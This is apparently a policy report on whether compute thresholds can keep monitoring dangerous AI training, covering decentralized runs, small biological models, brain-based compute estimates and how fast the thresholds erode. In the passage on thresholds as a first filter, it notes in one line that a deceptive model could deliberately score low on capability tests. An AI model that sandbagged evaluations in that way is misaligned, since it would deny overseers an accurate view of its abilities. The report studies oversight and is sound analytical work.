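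The compute figures use the 6*ND* rule. Pluralis measured slightly more for its own run, 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. All three runs are far below the European threshold and further below the American ones. They are above 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require approval, but below 10^24 FLOP, where it would ban training.

Prime Intellect successfully used DiLoCo to train a model, INTELLECT-1, across continents. Participants, whom the company had approved in advance, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates. The model wasn't very capable. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it scored 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Meta's smaller Llama 2 7B, which was trained on twice as many tokens, scored 42%.

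Anyone with the right hardware could help train Covenant-72B, and a blockchain system rewarded participants for useful work. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, over links limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. The chips were therefore training almost 95% of the time. The batch sizes and round lengths imply that the run took about 80 days.

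Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored lower than Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3%. The training data also differed, so these scores can't show exactly how much the slow links reduced quality, but they suggest the reduction was modest. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

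Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind up to that point. The blockchain company 0G Labs disputes this. MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026) describes a 107-billion-parameter model that 0G Labs says it trained with China Mobile in July 2025. The article doesn't give the number of training tokens, so the model's training compute is unknown.

Pluralis-8B is the most relevant of the three, because its contributors didn't use top-end AI chips. It trained for 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, on 330 contributors' machines, which joined and left during the run. At most about 60 took part at any one time. Each needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second, and the median speed was 703. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak chip speed as a comparable cluster of H100s.

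Avraham and colleagues judged the result by its training loss, which was slightly higher than that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference run covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It used the same compressed design, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines and connections but not from compression. When the researchers compared the compressed design with an ordinary run on a model of about 1 billion parameters, they found no visible difference in loss.

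The Fair Observer opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) claims that Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were trained entirely outside corporate data centers, and that Pluralis-8B used thousands of GPUs. The published details of Pluralis-8B contradict this. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on its own machines in a data center, and supplied four machines for each of the five parts in between. The first and last parts accounted for 30% of the network's peak computing power. If Pluralis used the same kind of GPU throughout, it supplied more than half of the total.

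The contributors' machines weren't all home computers either. Over the whole run, 55% had a gaming card (an RTX 4090 or 5090), 22% had an L40S, which is a data center card, and the rest had professional workstation cards. By late June the L40S was the most common card in the network, and the two gaming cards made up only about 40%. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming computer has, which suggests that many contributors were using servers. Pluralis-8B shows that cards without fast links can train a model together over the internet, but not yet that ordinary households could do so without a company's servers.

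A later run may have used only gaming cards. BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) reports that a team called Chutes trained an 8-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s for $6,500. Like the 0G Labs claim, it doesn't include the number of training tokens.

Small teams can do much larger runs in the conventional way. Marin, an open project with ten full-time staff, began training a model with 23 billion active parameters in August 2026 and plans to train it on 18 trillion tokens (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The full run would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

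### Whether volunteers could reach the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized training at frontier scale is probably technically feasible, but that developers are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade. The largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew fivefold a year. The largest decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run. If both rates continued, they would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years.

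The 2026 runs fall short of that growth rate. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier, while growth of 20-fold a year would have meant about 40 times as much. Eightfold growth in 15 months is a little over fivefold a year, which is about the frontier's long-run rate, so at that pace the gap would hardly close. However, two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and a single well-funded project could raise the growth rate.

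The new evidence mostly supports Epoch AI's argument about bandwidth, which started from INTELLECT-1, a model trained with only basic compression. Epoch argued that sending less data would allow a model eight times as large, and so a run with 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training would multiply the compute by another four. The later Covenant-72B was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, and communication took up a far smaller share of its training time. But even a 256-fold increase would give only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thirtieth of Grok 4's training compute. Training at frontier scale over ordinary connections therefore depends on combining further techniques that nobody has tested together at that size.

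Epoch AI probably overestimated the computing power already available for training over the internet. It estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than the largest data centers of the time. The figures from Lidin and colleagues imply that the network processed about 200 million tokens per 21-minute round, which works out to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. By that measure, the largest data centers were more than 4,000 times faster. Epoch AI's figure is close to the chips' theoretical peak speed, which may explain the difference.

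To estimate how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI looked at two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, 100 days of training would use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's training run. The Bitcoin network includes about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money spent on AI could pay for a one-gigawatt data center and a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train language models, so the comparison shows only how much investment a decentralized network can attract when it pays people to take part.

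The Folding@home figure is dated because graphics cards have become much faster. Kryś and colleagues put the project's peak at 280,000 GPUs. The same number of RTX 5090s, running at 20% of their peak speed as the machines in the middle of Pluralis-8B's chain did, could complete about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Few volunteers own a card that fast, so a real network of that size would complete less.

Pluralis easily attracted enough contributors for a small run. Machines at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and 208 got in. The rest were kept out mostly because the network was full. But 612 is far fewer than 280,000, and both 2026 projects limited participation for practical reasons. Covenant-72B accepted updates from at most 20 participants per round. Pluralis decided against adding machines to the slowest part of its network, because more copies of the same layers would have drifted further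 apart and slowed learning. When outside contributors joined, the network's coordination messages took about ten times as long. Epoch AI expected unreliable machines and coordination to be solvable engineering problems, and at this scale they were. Nobody has shown that the same solutions work with thousands of participants.

Leading companies can also adopt any method that makes decentralized training more efficient, as Kryś and colleagues point out, so better methods alone won't close the gap.

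A network may not have to reach the frontier to train a dangerous model, however. At Pluralis-8B's usual speed, about 14,000 such machines could perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and about 1,400 could perform 10^24 FLOP in the same time. These estimates assume that a larger network loses no efficiency.

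## Narrow models and learning methods that may need little compute

Volunteers would need thousands of gaming cards only if a dangerous model takes 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP to train, and it might take far less. A model that does one thing well may be enough for some kinds of harm, and researchers may discover a learning method that produces broadly capable models from small training runs.

### What a single skill costs

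Shavit conceded that narrow capabilities can take little compute, and one of the two papers he cited describes a language model that writes proteins instead of text. Image recognition is another example. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) quotes a figure of about 10^19 FLOP for training ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do that in seven hours.

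Governments have worried most about narrow models in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids and a gene is a stretch of DNA, so a string of letters can represent either one. A biological sequence model learns from such strings much as a language model learns from text. It can predict a protein's shape, estimate a mutation's effects, or propose new proteins. Drug and vaccine researchers use these models, but the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful.

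The largest such model known in early 2024 was xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap trained it on 768 A100 chips for a little over five months. Other leading models of the time, such as Meta's ESM2-15B, took around 10^22 FLOP, which a single server with eight H100s could now do in about five weeks.

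More recent biological models still take far less compute to train than frontier models. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biological models released since September 2024. For the small subset with compute estimates, training compute ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. One H100 could complete the smallest run in about four minutes, while the largest would occupy about 290 H100s for 100 days. GPT-6 Astra's training run reportedly used a thousand times as much compute as the largest of these.

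Biological models are not catching up quickly either. Epoch AI first estimated that their training compute grew eight- to tenfold a year in the six years to early 2024. It later analyzed two types of model separately and found that growth had slowed for both. The largest protein language models have grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with an uncertainty range of two- to sixfold. Specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, use about a tenth as much compute and have grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2022.

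Epoch AI thinks data limits these models more than compute does. Public databases contain about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, roughly ten times as many as the leading models of early 2024 had used. But most entries are bare sequences, with little information about what the protein does. The main collection of protein structures measured in the laboratory had only about 213,000 entries and was growing by 6.5% a year.

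A shortage of data limits a government laboratory with thousands of chips almost as much as a student with one chip. Training compute is therefore a poor predictor of what a biological model can do, and an even worse predictor of who could build it.

### A lower threshold for biology

The United States briefly had a separate threshold for these models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

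Another clause of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covers foreign customers who rent American computers to train large models. It describes the hardware as a single data center with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the data center would reach the biological threshold in about 40 minutes. A biological model could therefore be trained on much smaller hardware, which inspectors would miss if they looked only for data centers of that size.

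xTrimoPGLM-100B was six times over the lower threshold, and more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. But the threshold depended on the word "primarily". Galactica, a language model from 2022, took more than 10^23 FLOP and learned partly from protein and gene databases. Most of its training data was text, so Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably wouldn't have applied. The same was true of any general model below 10^26 FLOP, however much biology it had learned along the way.

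President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. The European and state laws on frontier models have no lower threshold for biology.

### How much risk these models add

Researchers have counted risky biological models more often than they have measured the risk they pose. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi (2026) summarizes an assessment, backed by more than 30 countries, that found 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse. This figure doesn't measure how much more harm a person could do with one of these tools than with older software and published research.

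In Epoch AI's survey, only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, and only 3.2% had any documented safeguards. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models. Some developers of biology-specific models do take precautions. For example, the Arc Institute excluded certain virus sequences from the training data for Evo 2, its model of genomes. Universities build most of the models in the survey, so a rule covering these models would have to reach hundreds of research groups, while rules for frontier models mostly affect a handful of companies.

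There is a good argument that general models matter more than narrow ones. A protein model returns a protein sequence or a predicted shape. Its user has to know what to ask for, recognize a bad answer, and make and test the result in a laboratory, so the model helps a trained biologist far more than a beginner. A general model can explain each stage in plain language and answer questions when something goes wrong, so it could let more people attempt an attack. The strongest open-weight general models have taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

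The biosecurity organization SecureBio reports that frontier general models now score higher than human experts on tests of biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Skeptics reply that these tests don't measure tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and can't easily get from instructions. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes get past the barrier, though a case from chemistry can't settle how hard the biology is.

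Unlike beginners, skilled groups might benefit more from a narrow tool than from a tutor, because they need less teaching and are better able to use the tool. Researchers have studied skilled groups less than beginners, although skilled groups may be the more serious threat.

General and narrow models are also increasingly used together. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can now operate biological software on a user's instructions, so the user no longer has to be a programmer. The specialized software still adds capability. NTI cites a November 2025 study in which specialized models were better than general-purpose DNA models at predicting how active a gene would be, though fine-tuning might close the gap. When a general model is combined with a specialized one, only the general model needs a large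 training run. If that model is already public, a rule on large runs comes too late, and the biological model may be too small for the rule to cover.

Monitoring small biological training runs would become urgent if a controlled study, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, found that people with a biological model trained with little compute got much further than people with only a general model and ordinary software. It would be even more urgent if beginners who used the biological model through an AI agent gained as much as specialists did. A large public dataset linking sequences to their effects in living things would also be a warning sign, because a shortage of such data now limits these models.

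### A lifetime of computation

A narrow model trained with little compute is dangerous only in its own field, but a way to train a model with broad, human-like ability using little compute would undermine every compute threshold. The human brain is a reason to think such a method may exist.

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher with a background in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts about how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software. A person of about 32 has lived for 10^9 seconds. Multiplying the two gives the computation in a human life so far:

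$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second}\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds}=10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

About 80 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do this much computation in a year. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, it would cost around $1 million. GPT-6 Astra's training took about a thousand times as much computation.

Those chips would fit 32 years of experience into one year of training, so after training they could run 32 copies of the system at human speed.

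Treating a human lifetime as a training run goes beyond what Carlsmith claimed, because it also assumes that a machine could learn from experience as efficiently as a person does. He estimated how much computation it takes to run a system with human abilities, and warned that training a machine learning system takes far more computation than using it once.

### Byrnes's case for modest hardware

Steven Byrnes, who doubts the published rates of algorithmic progress in language models, thinks even 10^24 FLOP is much too high. He reasons from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks the cortex starts out more or less random and gets nearly all its knowledge from learning.

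The plan for building the brain has to fit into the human genome, and evolution changed that plan only slightly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design later invented farming, computers and rockets, which had no obvious counterpart in the lives of early humans. Byrnes infers that the brain uses a fairly simple and very general learning algorithm. He thinks language models lack such an algorithm, and that developers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

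Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has about 10^14 of them, and each passes on a signal roughly once every ten seconds, which makes 10^13 signals per second. He thinks one operation is enough to represent each signal. A programmer who understood the algorithm could also run it directly instead of imitating nerve cells, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Byrnes guesses this would reduce the computation by a factor of about 100. He therefore regards 10^14 FLOP per second, about the speed of an RTX 4090 gaming card, as a very conservative upper limit. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a single computer with that card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

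In 2025 he extended the claim to training, guessing that the new method would need less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models published that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6*ND* rule, so a thousandth would be 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. An RTX 5090 could do that much computation in about 11 months. That amount is also well below 10^22 FLOP, the lowest limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

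Byrnes concludes that if he is right, tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world could train such a system, and knowing where all the large data centers are would help governments only slightly. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that a dramatically more efficient approach could make training thresholds obsolete. He calls this possibility speculative, but says it would be almost impossible to reverse because governments can't make researchers forget a method.

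### How fast the brain computes

Carlsmith's central estimate is in the middle of a range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. His preferred method multiplies the number of synapses (10^14 to 10^15) by the signals each receives per second (0.1 to 1) and by the operations needed to represent each signal (1 to 100). He also checked the result by methods such as scaling up from artificial systems that imitate part of the brain's visual system, and estimating how much computation the laws of physics allow on the brain's energy supply. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10%.

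| Speed needed to match the brain (FLOP per second) | Compute in 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | H100s needed to do it in a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 1 | Treaty proposal's limit for approval |
| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper limit) | 10^23 | 8 | Revoked US threshold for biological models |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 10^24 | 80 | Treaty proposal's limit for prohibition |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 7,900 | Threshold in California, New York and Illinois |
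| 10^21 | 10^30 | 79 million | 1,000 times GPT-6 Astra's reported run |

At the low end of Carlsmith's main range, one chip is enough for a lifetime of learning, while at the high end it takes a cluster that inspectors could expect to find. Carlsmith says the science is "very far from settled" and that his methods can't identify the minimum compute needed, since a computer may be able to do the same tasks more efficiently than a brain.

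Memory could matter more than speed. Storing one byte for every synapse would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. At the 16 bytes per parameter that ordinary training requires, it would take 20,000 H100s, even though 80 could do the arithmetic. Byrnes replies that the brain uses many synapses to hold the same piece of information. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. After a reader reminded him of people who have memorized thousands of books, he raised this to 100 gigabytes, which would fit on two H100s.

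Jacob Cannell, whose criticism Byrnes reports, disagrees and thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs. He thinks this is mainly because of memory, since compressing what the brain stores would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. If Cannell is right, a rule that counts operations would fail to catch the method, but training would still need a cluster large enough for inspectors to look for.

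### What a newborn starts with

Counting only the computation a human brain does in a lifetime leaves out what evolution did beforehand. Newborns already have a brain with its main connections in place, rules for changing those connections, and drives such as curiosity and an interest in faces and voices. These all affect what children learn and how quickly.

The genome limits how much of this can be ready-made knowledge. It has about 3 billion letters that carry at most two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify 10^14 synapses one by one. Byrnes therefore has a good case that children inherit something closer to a design for a learner, and nothing like the parameters of a trained model.

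Finding a brain-like design may take much more compute than running it. Suppose researchers tried a million variations on such a design and gave each one a lifetime of 10^24 FLOP. The search would take 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times as much as GPT-6 Astra's run, and evolution has tried vastly more than a million variations. Engineers can work with more foresight than evolution, so they wouldn't have to repeat its search. But the brain is evidence only that a good learning algorithm can run on little compute, not that anyone can find one with little compute.

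Children also have teachers, a body, and years of experience interacting with the world. Byrnes expects that developers could compress a human upbringing into a couple of weeks of training by running many parts of it at once. This is easier with books and simulations than with physical experiments, which can't be sped up.

### The missing algorithm

Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has this algorithm. He says neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and simulations based on those theories have no practical use. He argues that this doesn't make a discovery unlikely, because people could have put wheels on suitcases long before they did, and Bitcoin could have appeared years earlier. But he concedes that inventions with huge profit potential rarely go overlooked for long.

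Other researchers doubt that there is much left to discover. Beren Millidge, who argued that most recent progress came from better data, has written that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Several newer designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, perform about as well as the transformer but not much better. Perhaps all of them are approaching a limit that any method would face, but their similar results could also come from a shared weakness that the brain doesn't have.

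Hardware hasn't been the obstacle so far. Developers have had access to 10^24 FLOP for years, and even a small team such as Marin's can now attempt a larger run. No developer has announced a system that learns as Byrnes describes. If Carlsmith's central estimate is about right, they lack the method. In that case, a limit on chips would delay its discovery only if the search itself took a lot of compute.

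Byrnes expects researchers who publish experiments with small models to discover a brain-like learning method. The transformer is a precedent in his favor, since developing it took little compute, but its advantage showed even in tiny models. A brain-like method might need much more training before its advantage showed. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from nothing and had to work its way up to human level. If every informative experiment took a full lifetime of 10^24 FLOP, a thousand experiments would use as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's training. The leading companies would then probably find the method first, and people with less hardware could use it only after it leaked or someone published it.

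### Early signs of a cheaper method

Governments might have little time to react. Byrnes expects the new method to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years, and possibly in no time at all. That forecast depends on the same unproven premises as his hardware estimates, but it is still a reason to look for signs in small experiments instead of waiting for an impressive product.

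The clearest sign that a new learning method needs much less compute would be performance that improves much faster than the transformer's as compute increases. A record in a single contest would be much weaker evidence. If the method's lead over the transformer kept growing over several factors of ten in compute, as the transformer's did over its predecessor, and appeared in unrelated skills such as language, programming and controlling robots, every existing threshold would need to be recalculated.

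Unusually fast learning would also support Byrnes's view. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model reads, and deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar without being taught one. Byrnes also points out that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. A small model that matched these feats starting from random weights would be strong evidence for his view, particularly if other laboratories could reproduce the result on a few gaming GPUs.

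## How long monitoring thresholds can keep up

A monitoring threshold works as long as a dangerous model takes more compute to train than people can use unnoticed. Better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering what it takes to train one. Developers with the most hardware can also use these advances to build models with new abilities first. A government therefore has to ask how many years the threshold will work, and how far ahead the leading developers will be in that time.

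### Who gains from cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put both effects into one short model. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy a compute budget *b*, which in turn gives a model with performance *p*:

$$b=f_h(i),\qquad p=f_a(b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big).$$

Cheaper chips improve *f_h* and better algorithms improve *f_a*. Both make a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same money also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

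The cost of reaching a given performance would fall 4.5-fold a year if algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the price of computation kept falling at its recent rate. If a company spent $500 million training a model with a dangerous ability, a start-up could match it for $5 million about three years later, and a person could match it for $5,000 after almost eight years. By the time the start-up could match it, $500 million would buy the equivalent of a hundred of the company's original runs.

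The developers that spend the most on training usually reach a dangerous ability first. Governments that monitor them therefore get a warning before the ability spreads, though monitoring doesn't stop the spread. These developers also raise their budgets faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead will shrink even if the leaders keep outspending everyone. They compare a company whose training budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both start at $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Both benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year and chips that improve 1.4-fold. Their scaling law is

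$$L(C)=1.7+1070\,C^{-0.155}.$$

If *C*₀ is the starting compute, *α* the exponent 0.155, and *g*_a, *g*_h and *g*_i the yearly growth factors for algorithms, hardware and investment, then the gap in loss after *t* years is

$$\Delta L(t)=1070\,C_0^{-\alpha}\left[(g_a g_h)^{-\alpha t}-(g_a g_h g_i)^{-\alpha t}\right].$$

The gap grows at first because the company spends more. Later it shrinks, because both losses approach 1.7 and can't fall below it. The peak comes at

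$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{\alpha\ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_a g_h g_i)}{\ln(g_a g_h)}\right)\approx 3.3\ \text{years},$$

when the gap is about 0.20. After ten years it is down to 0.09, although the company now spends about $340 million on a run and the meek developer still spends $1,000. The date of the peak depends heavily on the scaling law. With an older one from 2020, it comes after about ten years.

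The two papers disagree about how much a small improvement in loss adds to a model's abilities. Pilz and colleagues assume that higher performance keeps bringing new abilities unless the task has a ceiling, as reading handwritten digits does. Gundlach and colleagues assume that most abilities follow loss, so two models with nearly equal losses have nearly the same abilities.

The second assumption suits a model that learns to imitate a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure it holds for reinforcement learning or synthetic data, both of which leading developers now use heavily. They also doubt that it holds for contests, where a slight advantage can decide who wins. Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability too. A model that is 99% reliable on each step completes a 32-step task 72% of the time, while one that is 95% reliable completes it 19% of the time.

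The researchers' own data are mixed on whether smaller, cheaper models are catching up with the best. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best commercial models by 2025. But when the researchers used parameter counts as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap between small and large models seemed to stay constant or even grow.

The meek developer eventually reaches any given loss above 1.7 under either set of assumptions, so both papers imply that a fixed threshold will at some point miss models with a given dangerous ability. The size of the leaders' advantage determines how long governments have a "governance window", Gundlach and colleagues' term for the period in which a few large organizations can study powerful models before everyone has something similar.

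### A timeline

If the first model with a dangerous ability takes *C*_need FLOP, people can use *C*_free FLOP without being monitored, and the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then the time until someone could train such a model unmonitored is

$$t=\frac{\ln\left(C_{\text{need}}/C_{\text{free}}\right)}{\ln g}.$$

The table assumes that a dangerous ability first appears in a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's. It uses four published annual rates: 1.6-fold from small training runs, threefold from the 2024 study of pretraining, tenfold from Epoch AI's review, and 60-fold from the top of MIRI's estimates.

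| Compute available without monitoring | 1.6× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (where the proposed treaty's ban starts) | 13 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP (16 H100s for a year) | 17 years | 7.1 years | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP (one gaming card for most of a year) | 26 years | 11 years | 5.4 years | 3.0 years |

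The table counts the time from when the first model with the ability appears, which may not have happened yet, to when the training run could begin. The finished model would arrive some months later. If the ability first appeared in a run ten times smaller, all the times in a column would shrink by the same amount: 4.9 years in the 1.6-fold column, 2.1 years in the threefold column, one year in the tenfold column and about seven months in the 60-fold column.

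Uncertainty about the rate matters far more than uncertainty about the starting point. With a 60-fold gain, a government would barely have time to pass a law before 10^24 FLOP was enough to train a dangerous model, whereas with a 1.6-fold gain it could also build an inspectorate and replace a generation of chips.

Faster chips shorten some of these times but not others. They don't affect a limit on total operations, such as 10^24 FLOP, or the treaty's limit on hardware, because Scher and colleagues count hardware in H100 equivalents. A limit of 16 chips of any kind would be weaker, since 16 Rubins do about four times as much work as 16 H100s.

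Gaming cards are different because nobody proposes to cap their speed. If their speed grew 1.49-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for AI chips' performance per dollar, one card would be enough after 8.3 years instead of 11 with a threefold yearly algorithmic gain, and after 4.6 years instead of 5.4 with a tenfold gain. Gaming cards may improve more slowly, since the RTX 5090 is only about a quarter faster than its predecessor in 16-bit arithmetic.

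### Why the rate may not stay constant

The formula assumes that each year brings the same gain. Gains may slow, because some of the biggest improvements save less compute in smaller runs and others, such as the early gains from reasoning models, can't be repeated.

If the requirement falls tenfold a year for two years and then 1.6-fold a year, it reaches 10^24 FLOP after 5.4 years, about the same as with a steady threefold gain. But it takes almost 19 years to come within reach of a single gaming card, compared with 11 at the steady rate. A rate measured over the past two years may therefore give a fair estimate of when small clusters become sufficient, but a poor one for home computers.

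Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research, or if someone finds a method that learns as efficiently as a brain. Such a method could cut the computing requirement a thousandfold within months, a drop that no yearly rate would capture.

These rates stop mattering once a dangerous model's parameters are public, because outsiders can download it long before they could afford to train it.

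### Thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defense of thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. They argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but because each correlation is imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They want regulators to use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine which safety measures their developers must take.

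Heim and Koessler argue by comparing training compute with the other measures a regulator could use. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they can only be run once a model exists. Experts also disagree about how to do them well, and a developer, or even a deceptive model, could deliberately produce a low score. There is no agreed way to measure effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet.

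In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute closely tracks risk and warned that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role they propose for thresholds and misdescribes the existing rules. They agree that compute is a crude measure, and they want regulators to keep revising the thresholds. The two sides still disagree about whether an imperfect filter is worth having.

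Events since then support Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds. Kimi K2.5, for example, roughly matched Grok 4's performance while staying below the European threshold. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually. They also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to it. That share has since grown, so a rule that followed their advice would miss a growing part of the compute used in training.

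A compute threshold is a crude filter, but it still helps regulators decide, before training starts, whom to ask for information, provided the law has another way to reach dangerous models below the threshold. None of the above offers a better way to make that decision. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reaches a similar conclusion, treating a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny that needs a built-in way to be updated.

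Updating a threshold is hard because there are reasons to move it in both directions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models it covers are harmless, and the fact that more small companies and universities cross any given threshold as training gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler mention tying the threshold automatically to the largest training run so far, perhaps at a tenth of its size. That would keep the number of covered models small, but the threshold would rise while the compute needed for a known dangerous ability fell.

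Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole approach. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller 2024) argues that "AI" is a label for many uses of computing, with no clear boundary. In his view, governing AI would therefore mean governing chips, networks, data, cloud companies and software. He thinks proposals to do so either are unworkable or would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree and harm free expression and competition. His later paper, *It's just distributed computing*, makes the same point by tracing large-scale machine learning back through the history of the internet.

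Mueller's objection is weaker for the largest training runs than for AI in general. A run on 100,000 AI chips in one place is easy to tell apart from ordinary computing, and a rule can cover it without covering personal computers. The objection gets stronger as dangerous training requires less hardware. If one gaming card were enough, a government that wanted to prevent such training would have to supervise personal computers, much as Mueller describes.

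*Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) notes that people called for a pause in 2023 and humanity has survived. That is weak evidence about monitoring thresholds, because the models that worry governments most in 2026 didn't exist in 2023.

### Compute or capability in the law

Europe's AI Act uses both a capability test and a compute threshold. As Heim and Koessler explain, the legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that exceeds the compute threshold is presumed to meet this test, but its provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

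The act's capability test may not make up for falling compute requirements, because it compares models with each other. Heim and Koessler read it as covering whichever models are at the frontier at a given time. An older model could therefore no longer meet the test while still having a dangerous ability, and the Commission would have to designate it on the act's other ground, an equivalent impact.

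California, New York and Illinois use compute alone to decide which models to cover. Earlier American proposals mostly did the same. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King included a compute threshold for evaluating and licensing models. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have set several levels, with registration and tests for smaller models and a permit for larger ones.

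The Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April, would regulate hardware instead. It would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). This rule wouldn't need updating every time an algorithm improved, but it would help only while training dangerous models requires those chips.

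### Lowering the threshold

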